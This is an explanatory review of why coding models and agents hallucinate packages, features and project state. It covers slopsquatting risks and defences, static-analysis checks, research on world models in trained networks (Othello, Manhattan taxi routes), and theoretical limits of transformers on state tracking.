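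The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a 2023 model. On the controls, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so they could have refused much more often before caution became a problem.

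Larger models did much better on impossible algorithms and requirements, but not on things that merely don't exist:

| Model size (parameters) | Impossible algorithms and requirements | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

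The models up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form and the larger ones did not, which may exaggerate the effect of size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe. The 120-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter versions both hallucinated on 46% of all the impossible requests. On nonexistent packages and features, their rates were 80% and 79%.

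A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks and forums often explain why no program can solve the halting problem, while hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist. A model also can't tell from memory whether an unfamiliar package is fictional or was released after the model's training ended. Even a model with more parameters would need to check the package registry to find out.

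One request mentions a deadline and asks for code that loads environment variables from a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an install command, showed how to load the package at the start of a program, and listed options for the file path, the encoding and a debug mode. It also gave a TypeScript version and sound advice not to commit the file to version control. The three options are real options of `dotenv`, a popular package for this job. In effect the model described a real library under a false name, which makes the error hard to spot by reading. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

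Models elaborated on other inventions in the same way. When a request mentioned the nonexistent Rust compiler flag `-Zsecure-runtime`, gpt-oss 120B said that the flag was still unstable and gave a troubleshooting table. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a fictional Rust package the version number 0.1.0. Such details normally suggest that a writer has consulted the documentation. MiniMax-M3 invented two methods for classes in Java's standard library even on a control task that had a solution.

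The models hallucinated less often when a request looked visibly odd. They hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those with a correctly spelled but fictional npm package. They also hallucinated more often on requests that sounded like approved routine work than on questions. The rate was 64% when the code was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one framing, so differences between the requests may explain some of this gap.

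The 54% is not an estimate of how often an agent invents things in ordinary work. The study includes no closed frontier model, the models had no tools, and the requests plant the false names. DeepSeek-V3.2, which both Churilov and Dasu and colleagues tested, shows how much the planting matters. It volunteered an invented package in 2.7% of its responses to Churilov's prompts, but went along with all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages. (DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer model around the time of Churilov's run.)

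Real projects can also give an agent names of things that don't exist. The README in the `tidetable` repository named a settings key that no longer existed, and the agent used it. An agent would be in the same position if whoever wrote a ticket misremembered a package's name, and the ticket would use the kind of routine wording that went with higher error rates.

### When somebody registers the name

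An invented package name becomes a security risk once somebody else can predict it. Anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker who notices that a model keeps recommending the same nonexistent package can publish harmful code under that name. A developer who follows the recommendation then installs the attacker's code, which may run during installation. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. If several companies' models invent the same name, the users of all those models are at risk.

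Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names in his data, or about 1%, had become real packages within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers away, so the 1% is not a rate of attacks. The models also recommended at least 23 other packages whose malware the registries had already removed.

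His list of the 104 shared names was public for six months by mistake, which let him test whether attackers were looking for such lists. If they were, they should have registered a larger share of the published names than of comparable unpublished ones. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of 101 unpublished ones. This is weak reassurance, because a study of this size could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

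Looking up each name before installing it catches an invented package only while the name is unregistered. Once an attacker has published a package under that name, the lookup finds it, so Spracklen and colleagues reject a plain registry check as a defence. They consider a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity for instance, more effective, though somebody has to keep it up to date. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them. A registry entry shows only that somebody has published something under that name, regardless of when the check happens.

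Another approach is to give the model information about real packages before it answers. Spracklen and colleagues added to each prompt five statements about packages that might suit the task. This cut CodeLlama's rate of invented packages from 26.3% to 13.4%, but DeepSeek Coder's only from 16.1% to 12.2%. In the 2026 study of inference-time defences, retrieving such information cut the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. A model given real packages can still invent one, which a lookup of the exact name would detect.

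### Does running the code expose the invention?

Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that mistakes that produce no error are more dangerous than invented functions, which make many programmers stop trusting a model. Code that calls a nonexistent method fails as soon as somebody runs it, an automatic check that prose lacks. The programmer can then fix the call or pass the error message back to the model, and an agent that runs its own code can do this without help. Willison considers manual testing essential even when automated tests pass.

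Churilov leaves agents out of his study because the ability to look things up could eliminate package hallucinations. A hallucination that would have broken a chatbot's answer in 2024 may therefore add just one step to an agent's work. Rates measured on single answers are a poor guide to how many hallucinations remain in an agent's finished work.

The results of Dasu and colleagues mostly support Willison where invented packages and features are concerned. When a request named a nonexistent package or feature, they judged that 77% of hallucinations would cause an error when a tool parsed the imports, installed the packages or compiled the code, while 18% would run. In the 18%, the model typically wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Across all requests, 47% of hallucinations would cause an error and 43% would compile and run, with only a false comment, name or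 explanation to reveal them. About three quarters of that 43% came from requests for impossible algorithms and requirements.

The disagreement is partly about what "hallucination" means. Willison uses the word for references to code that doesn't exist, and his claim largely holds for those. He would count a false claim about working code among the mistakes he considers more dangerous. Such claims can be very hard to test. One request relied on the false assumption that an x86 processor always writes 64 bytes to memory in a single indivisible step. gpt-oss 120B supported the assumption with an invented quotation from Intel's manual and built a data structure for parallel programs on it. Code like this can pass every test and corrupt data only when two parts of a program happen to access the same data at the same time.

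Running the code also won't reveal an invented method if the line that calls it doesn't run. Python looks up a method only when it reaches the call, so if the tide program called an invented method to handle a failed download, it would work until a download failed. Willison makes a similar point about rarely used branches, and it applies to an agent's tests as much as to his own.

The most serious exception is an invented name that matches a registered package. The installation then succeeds, and there may be no error to correct. The package can be harmless, as when MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The real `pywfm` is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015, so the code would probably fail at the next step. If the package is malicious, the attempt to install it does the damage, because an install command downloads the package and may run its code. An agent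 that responds to "not found" by trying similar names could make this worse, since it would stop at the first name that installs. Checking a package's age, publisher and number of downloads before installing it would be safer.

### What static analysis can catch

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can flag an invented function in a branch that no test reaches, and can do so before anyone runs unfamiliar code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how well this works for Python with two standard checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and a grammar they generated from library documentation. They used tasks from DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench, three benchmarks whose problems require libraries. The code came from Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all far behind the models of late 2026.

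Depending on the model and the benchmark, these tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with library hallucinations. The upper figure overstates how well they detect hallucinations, because a checker can flag a bad program for an unrelated reason. In a manual review of 600 failures, Mypy and Pyright together identified the actual problem in 38% of cases on DS-1000, 10% on BigCodeBench and 4% on Odex. They also raised many false alarms. Only about a third of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error.

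The reviewers estimated how many of the failures a better static checker could plausibly catch. The upper limit was 77% on DS-1000, 70.5% on Odex and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. A static checker can't catch some errors because they depend on data available only when the program runs, such as a column with mixed types. Unclear benchmark tasks caused more than 30% of the apparent hallucinations on Odex and BigCodeBench, so the limit for real hallucinations may differ.

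Detecting an invented library feature did not reliably lead to a correct program. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked another model, o3-mini, to repair the failed code using the checker's output. With Pyright's output, the share of GPT-4's programs on DS-1000 that ran without an error rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. After repair, invented library features fell as a share of the remaining errors for all six models on DS-1000, but rose for five of the six on Odex. The repair did not necessarily add inventions on Odex, since removing other errors would also raise the share of inventions.

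The researchers also used the grammar to block invalid library calls while the three open models generated code. Invented calls became slightly rarer on Odex, results on the other two benchmarks were mixed, and the share of correct answers often fell. One task was to draw a horizontal stem plot with the library Matplotlib. Without the grammar, a model used a parameter called `use_line_collection`, which the study lists as imaginary, although older releases of Matplotlib had it. With the grammar, the model used only valid parameters but left out the horizontal orientation, so a search for invented names would miss the error.

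## Whether language models contain a model of the world

A package is either in the registry or not, so a model can learn its name as a single fact. But the contents of a project change with every edit, so to choose its next command, an agent must either reread the files or work out what they now contain from how they started and what has happened since. Researchers disagree about whether language models really work such things out or only seem to because they have read many similar texts. They usually frame the question as whether these models contain "world models".

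### A state space and a mapping

The dispute here is about whether an ordinary language model contains a world model. The press often uses "world model" to mean a separate kind of AI system, such as those that Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) says Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Google are developing.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give an exact definition. A world model consists of a state space Φ, the set of situations the world can be in, and a mapping

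φ: *X* → Φ

that assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*. In a board game, *x* is the list of moves so far and φ(*x*) is the resulting position. Several lists of moves can lead to the same position. A task fits the world model if its right answers depend only on the state, so that *y* = *g*(φ(*x*)) for some function *g*.

For the tide program, *x* could be the original files plus every command since, and φ(*x*) could be the files as they are now. If a colleague renames the settings key and then edits the README, the files end up the same as if she had made the changes in the opposite order, so the answer to "will the program start?" must also be the same.

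The researcher specifies Φ and φ, then tests whether a trained network contains something that matches them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the ideal match as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. If a move leads from one position to another, the same move should lead from the network's representation of the first position to its representation of the second.

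A network can match the world in some respects and fail in others. It may have a correct map, meaning that it represents the states and how actions connect them. It may also correctly represent which state it is currently in, which researchers call localization. Even with both, it may not use them when it acts. A driver with a perfect street map can take a wrong turn because she is lost or because she doesn't look at the map. In `tidetable`, the map includes the fact that a program crashes when it looks up a missing key. The agent probably represented that fact correctly, but it was wrong about which key the settings file currently contained, which is a failure of localization.

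### A board inside a network

Early evidence that such representations can arise from prediction alone came from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer GPT trained on 20 million random but legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. On games it had not seen, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When Li and colleagues left out every training game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

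They then looked for the board with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Their best probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used what the probe found, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one disc as being in a different state, then let the network continue. Its predictions fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found that the network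 represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. With those labels, a much simpler probe can read the board, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to change the network's representation of it.

### Legal turns and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a network could make almost no illegal moves and still behave as though its map of the streets were incoherent. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW" and an end token. They used real pickup and drop-off points and trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise in the street lengths, and random walks. The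 largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters, and the random-walk data contained 91 million rides.

Nearly 100% of the three networks' next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest. But a legal next step is weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column becomes illegal only when it is full.

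"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" treats the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and fixed rules for which tokens each state allows and which state each token leads to. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states of a minimal automaton allow different sets of continuations. But the shortest continuation that distinguishes two states may be long, and a test of single steps would then miss the difference.

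The tide program example has the same structure. If two workspaces differed only in whether the settings key was `timezone` or `tz`, every command the agent ran would have printed the same output in both. To tell them apart, the agent would have needed a further step, such as printing the settings file or starting the program.

The two tests that Vafa and colleagues propose therefore compare whole continuations:

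- Sequence compression takes two routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs for which it does.
- Sequence distinction takes routes that end in different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that truly separate the two states that the network also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that are genuine.

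The shortest-path network scored 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall. The random-walk network distinguished states almost perfectly, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.99, but scored only 0.50 on compression.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's rides implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a ride could not fit the map otherwise. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether scattered errors could account for this, they randomly corrupted turns in correct rides at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

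Detours did more practical damage. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 75% of turns, 51% of the random-walk network's rides were still valid, but the other two networks produced no valid rides.

The same paper includes a smaller test of large language models, with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, which here meant treating two sets of clues as equivalent when they allow the same arrangements. None of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored above 0.53.

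### A faithful map and a lost driver

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examines the inside of the same trained networks and argues that the random-walk network has a highly faithful map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of its position on that map.

To find the map, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection a direction in activation space. On held-out rides, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The activations also encoded the streets connecting the intersections. When tested on intersections it had not seen in training, a probe given a position and a turn found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

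A "teleportation" test showed that the network uses this representation. In each scene, the taxi was at an intersection one move from its goal. The researchers subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the direction of another intersection, from which a different turn led to the goal. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 scenes. It chose that turn in 8% of scenes when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

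The network also represents the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. A network can therefore represent the map and its own position well and still fail to reach the destination.

The impossible streets result from how the network represents intersections. It has to fit 4,516 intersection directions into a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in just 244. The directions therefore overlap, which is known as superposition, and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true position is normally much the strongest, but when it weakens and the background noise rises, the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The network then makes a turn that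 would be legal at the wrong intersection.

Many such slips are harmless because the network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. If it confuses two of them, the next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

The harmful errors mostly occur in situations that were rare in training. The map was reconstructed from what Beckmann and colleagues call stress rides, whose origins and destinations are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of them. In one set of stress rides, only 5% of states were at least 60 moves into a ride and still 20 or more moves from the goal, but 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move did so from such a state. This clustering of errors may also explain why randomly scattered errors did not reproduce the strange map. On rides with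 detours, where the researchers kept forcing the taxi away from its goal, the network made an illegal move 25.6% of the time.

Several interventions support interference as the cause. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the position signal and added noise on rides where the network represented its position correctly, the network began to make illegal moves. Removing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability of such moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of stress rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

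They also reinterpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed, the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes. The failures occurred in the continuations. A pair passes only if every move in 30 sampled continuations has a probability above 1% after the other route, and with a distant goal that can mean around 2,500 moves. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still had the right intersection at the end of both routes.

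This is good evidence against an incoherent map in the random-walk network, but not in the other two networks, as the table shows. The legal-turn and distinction scores come from Vafa and colleagues, and the rest from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Legal next turns (rounded) | Distinction recall | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Stress rides with no illegal move | Successful detour rides |
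|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 20% | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 24% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The 12.7% probably understates how much the shortest-path network represents. With a different kind of probe, Beckmann and colleagues read its position correctly 92% of the time, but edits based on that probe rarely changed its next turn in the right way, so the network seems to have made little use of that information. The network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps, presumably because efficient routes cover so little of what can happen in a city.

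Interference doesn't explain all of the random-walk network's failures either. Even when the researchers supplied the correct position after every move, 28% of detour rides failed. Training may explain some of the remaining failures. A narrower random-walk network, trained on the same data six times instead of once, lost track of its position about a third as often and succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides.

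### What a model falls back on

Even if a network contains a map, it may not apply that map to a new task. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues test this with an *inductive-bias probe*. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner uses when the data don't determine the answer. If a network has learned a world model, it should generalize from a few examples of a new task according to the state of the world.

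The probe works as follows when the states are finite and the answers are 0 or 1. The researchers give every state a random answer, fine-tune the network on 100 examples and record its predictions on new inputs. They repeat this with 100 such datasets. Writing *m̂*(*x*) for the fine-tuned network's prediction, they measure

R-IB = P(*m̂*(*x*) = *m̂*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m̂*(*x*) = *m̂*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

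R-IB is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs with different states get different predictions. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Their best-known result is about planets. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

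*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got results such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method that received the true state instead of the orbit recovered Newton's law every time.

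The network may have failed to recover the law because a light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the training data provided little signal about that mass. The experiment partly accounts for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which fixes the masses' contribution and leaves only the distance to vary. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed to recover the law.

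On Othello, the pretrained networks again generalized poorly by board position, tending to group different boards that allow the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often got discs wrong, but the boards it drew still had the right set of legal moves. The taxi network similarly stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, yet it also represents nearly every intersection separately. A bias toward legal moves therefore does not show that a network lacks the more detailed map.

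The Othello scores also need to be read with care, because the probe must have missed a good deal of what the pretrained transformer had learned about the board. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) Pretraining did not improve the transformer's score on either measure. Yet when the task was to tell which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

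Vafa and colleagues could not run the full probe on commercial language models, so they ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the force values only "outcomes". Newton's law makes the task easy, since within one system the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, and any of the ten values gives the constant. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

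Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three models, which date from 2025. It therefore seems more likely that they failed to apply the law than that they hadn't learned it, although five solar systems are too few to be sure.

### Marcus's claim and the best reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a much broader conclusion in his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of entities. Ordinary software has them. A chess program, for example, stores the position of each piece and updates it after every move. Language models have no such data structure that anyone can point to, and Marcus argues that they hallucinate largely for this reason.

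Chess is Marcus's main example. Language models play the opening well because it follows familiar sequences, but they make illegal moves once the game departs from those sequences. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to do that in a game. Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus argues that the models imitate text about chess without ever forming a model of the board. He knows of only one solid case, Othello-GPT, in which a generative model maintains and uses a full world model of even modest complexity.

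Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that people don't have clean world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. That may be true, but a language model that makes an illegal move has still made an error.

The taxi study is a stronger reply because it undermines Marcus's inference from illegal moves to the absence of a model of the board. The random-walk network made illegal moves and its apparent map was absurd, yet it contained nearly every intersection and street and used them to choose its turns. Its errors came from losing track of its position. Nobody could have told from its behavior alone that it had a map, so o3's illegal moves can't settle what o3 represents. There are also positive cases besides Othello. Beckmann and colleagues cite earlier studies, some published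 before Marcus's essay, that found world representations in networks trained on chess games and mazes.

His claim that language models never induce a proper world model of anything is therefore hard to maintain, unless "proper" means an explicit database. The weaker claim in his title, that the models are not *robust*, is much better supported. The taxi network failed in exactly the situations its training had hardly covered, and it drove through a building on 8.5% of long trips, which no ordinary navigation program would do. But his evidence on large language models comes from systems from 2025 or earlier, and it consists of individual failures rather than measured rates. Neither side has looked inside a leading model from late 2026 for a representation of a chess game, let alone of a code repository.

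### What carries over to programming

These experiments mostly used small networks trained on one kind of data, and none involved a coding agent. Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, while even a small repository has a practically unlimited number of possible states. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent will misjudge a project. Separate mathematical results address whether a transformer can follow a long series of changes at all.

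The taxi network also could not observe its surroundings and had to deduce its position from its own turns, whereas a coding agent can read its files directly. Marcus himself counts the file system as part of a word processor's model of its world, and by that standard every coding agent has access to a persistent, explicit and up-to-date record of its workspace. Reinforcing the taxi's position after every move served a similar purpose to rereading a file after every edit, although the agent must still use what it reads correctly.

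The problem with judging a world model by single steps carries over to coding agents, because it depends on the structure of the task and not on the size of the network. Most commands work in most workspaces, just as most columns are open in Connect Four on a tall board, so a long run of commands without an error is weak evidence that the agent has an accurate model of the project. Asking the agent about the state of the files, as *HalluWorld* does in a terminal, would give better evidence, as would commands whose output depends on the fact in question.

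The difference between the three taxi networks suggests that training data also matters. Training a coding model mainly on finished, correct code is something like training a taxi network on shortest paths. If the model also learns from its own failed commands and their consequences, it is exposed to more wrong turns and can reasonably be expected to cope better when something in a project is wrong, though the taxi and Othello results support this only by analogy.

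Access to the files also helps only if the agent reads them. The `tidetable` agent could see a reason to open `settings.toml` only if it knew how projects change, and it could not have learned that from a folder listing.

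## Keeping track of a state that changes

A coding agent is tracking state when it works out what a project now looks like from the commands it has run instead of rereading the files. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes a state-tracking problem as a text that gives a sequence of updates to a world, followed by a question about the world's final state. Mathematicians know a good deal about how hard this problem is for very simple worlds, and their results show limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass through its layers.

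### Five variables and a run of swaps

Suppose a program gives the variables `a` to `e` the values 1 to 5 and then swaps pairs of them:

| Line | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap a and c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap c and e | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Swap b and d | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap a and e | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At the end, `e` holds 3. The last line alone isn't enough to work this out, because it only gives `e` the value `a` held, which was set three lines earlier. The order also matters, since `e` would end up with 5 if the first two swaps were reversed.

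Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, so any sequence of swaps, however long, has the same effect as one of 120 rearrangements. These rearrangements, combined by doing one after another, form the symmetric group S₅. Its *word problem* is to take a sequence of rearrangements *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ and find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. An ordinary program can do this with a 120-by-120 table and one lookup per rearrangement.

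Some tracking problems are much easier. Whether a light is on after many presses of its switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd, so their order doesn't matter. But Merrill and colleagues prove that working out a chess position from a list of moves that gives only the square each piece leaves and the square it reaches is at least as hard as the S₅ problem.

### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

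A transformer passes text up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer handles every position in the text at once. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that the model can therefore compute the state after an update only in a layer above the one that holds the state before it. The state moves up the stack with every update until there are no layers left. A model with 60 layers that worked this way could follow about 60 updates.

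The model could handle many more swaps by merging them in pairs. One layer would combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, and the layer above would merge the results in the same way. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the input, while a trained model has a fixed number of layers. To handle inputs of every length, the model would need a shortcut that always takes the same number of rounds, as counting does for the light switch.

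Whether S₅ has such a shortcut is a question about circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 when at least *k* of their inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The argument then has three steps:

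1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.
2. The S₅ word problem is NC¹-complete, as David Barrington proved in 1989. A constant-depth solution to it would therefore give a constant-depth solution to every problem in NC¹.
3. TC⁰ and NC¹ would then be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

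If the classes do differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the S₅ problem at every length. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds, because rearrangements of four or fewer have a simpler structure that TC⁰ circuits can track. Merrill and colleagues showed that the same limit applies to Mamba and similar state-space models, which read text step by step and had seemed better suited to tracking state.

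### Writing the state down

A chain of thought removes the barrier. Every token a model writes is fed back into its first layer, so it can write out the five values after one swap and start the next swap with those values in its context. Each pass then does only a small part of the work. A separate proof by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer can solve the S₅ problem at any length if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input.

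In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the right state after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 trials without visible reasoning. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it was right in 96 of 100, and in every trial with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. It wrote roughly 240 tokens per rearrangement at these lengths. With 256 rearrangements, it got the whole sequence of states right in only one of four trials.

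Lee also gave ten models documents about five people who keep swapping rooms, told them not to run code or use tools, and asked where everybody ended up. After 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right on all five documents, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon on four, and Grok 4.7 on one. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra were right on none. Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. Each of the longest documents took Opus 5.5 almost three minutes and cost $0.58. Five documents are too few to rank the models, but they show that some models of late 2026 can carry out a thousand dependent updates without a mistake.

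### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length. For any fixed length, a deep enough transformer can solve the problem, and combining two rearrangements takes a single round, so the theorem can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B failed to combine two. The model usually gave the latest rearrangement as the new state, which suggests that it had never learned to combine them without writing anything down. Lee states that the theorem does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. The illegal chess moves that o3 made after four and six moves also came far too early for the theorem to be a likely cause.

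Models also fail on tracking problems to which the theorem doesn't apply. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort state tracking into four levels, which correspond to different ways of assigning a value to a variable:

| Level | Example in code |
|---|---|
| Immutable assignment | `x = 4`, which nothing changes later |
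| Assignment by value | `x = 4`, then later `x = 2` |
| Assignment by self-reference | `x = x + 5` |
| Assignment by reference | `x = y`, or a swap of `x` and `y` |

S₅ belongs to the last of the four levels. Petty and colleagues prove that an idealized transformer can express everything in the other three. But the Gemini, Claude and GPT models they tested did well only on the two easiest levels, and accuracy on the other two fell steeply as the sequences got longer. Something other than the TC⁰ limit must therefore cause the errors on `x = x + 5`.

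One possible cause is that the model runs out of output tokens before it finishes. Lee ran part of the same benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On long self-reference problems, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 and hit the limit on all 13 failures, so it may not have lost track of the state. GPT-6 Sol solved only one of the 30 but hit the limit only twice, so it usually had enough tokens and still gave a wrong answer. With four times the limit and more reasoning effort, it solved four.

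It is also unclear how often programming needs the hardest kind of tracking. When an agent overwrites a file, the old contents no longer matter, so this is an assignment by value. Renaming and moving files can be more like swaps, because the result depends on what each name referred to before.

### Looking the state up

Mozer and colleagues distinguish tracking a state from looking one up. Transformers are very good at retrieving something that appears earlier in their context, but less reliable at keeping track of something that keeps changing. A coding agent can often look up the state instead of tracking it. After forty moves and renames, it can run `ls` to get the current file names, because the operating system has applied each command as it came. The agent then only has to find the right line in the latest output.

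Lee tested a related division of labour, in which the model listed the swaps in each 50-line passage and an ordinary program applied them in order. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document, including Terra and Luna, which had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time fell from 136 seconds to 10. Text this regular doesn't need a language model, because a simple pattern-matching program solved each document in under a millisecond. An agent could write such a program itself. When Lee gave Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a code tool on the two harder levels of the benchmark by Petty and colleagues, they solved 24 to 30 of the 30 problems in every set.

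Looking up the current state has limits too. A folder listing goes out of date, and it doesn't show what a running server holds in memory or which version of a module an open Python session has loaded.

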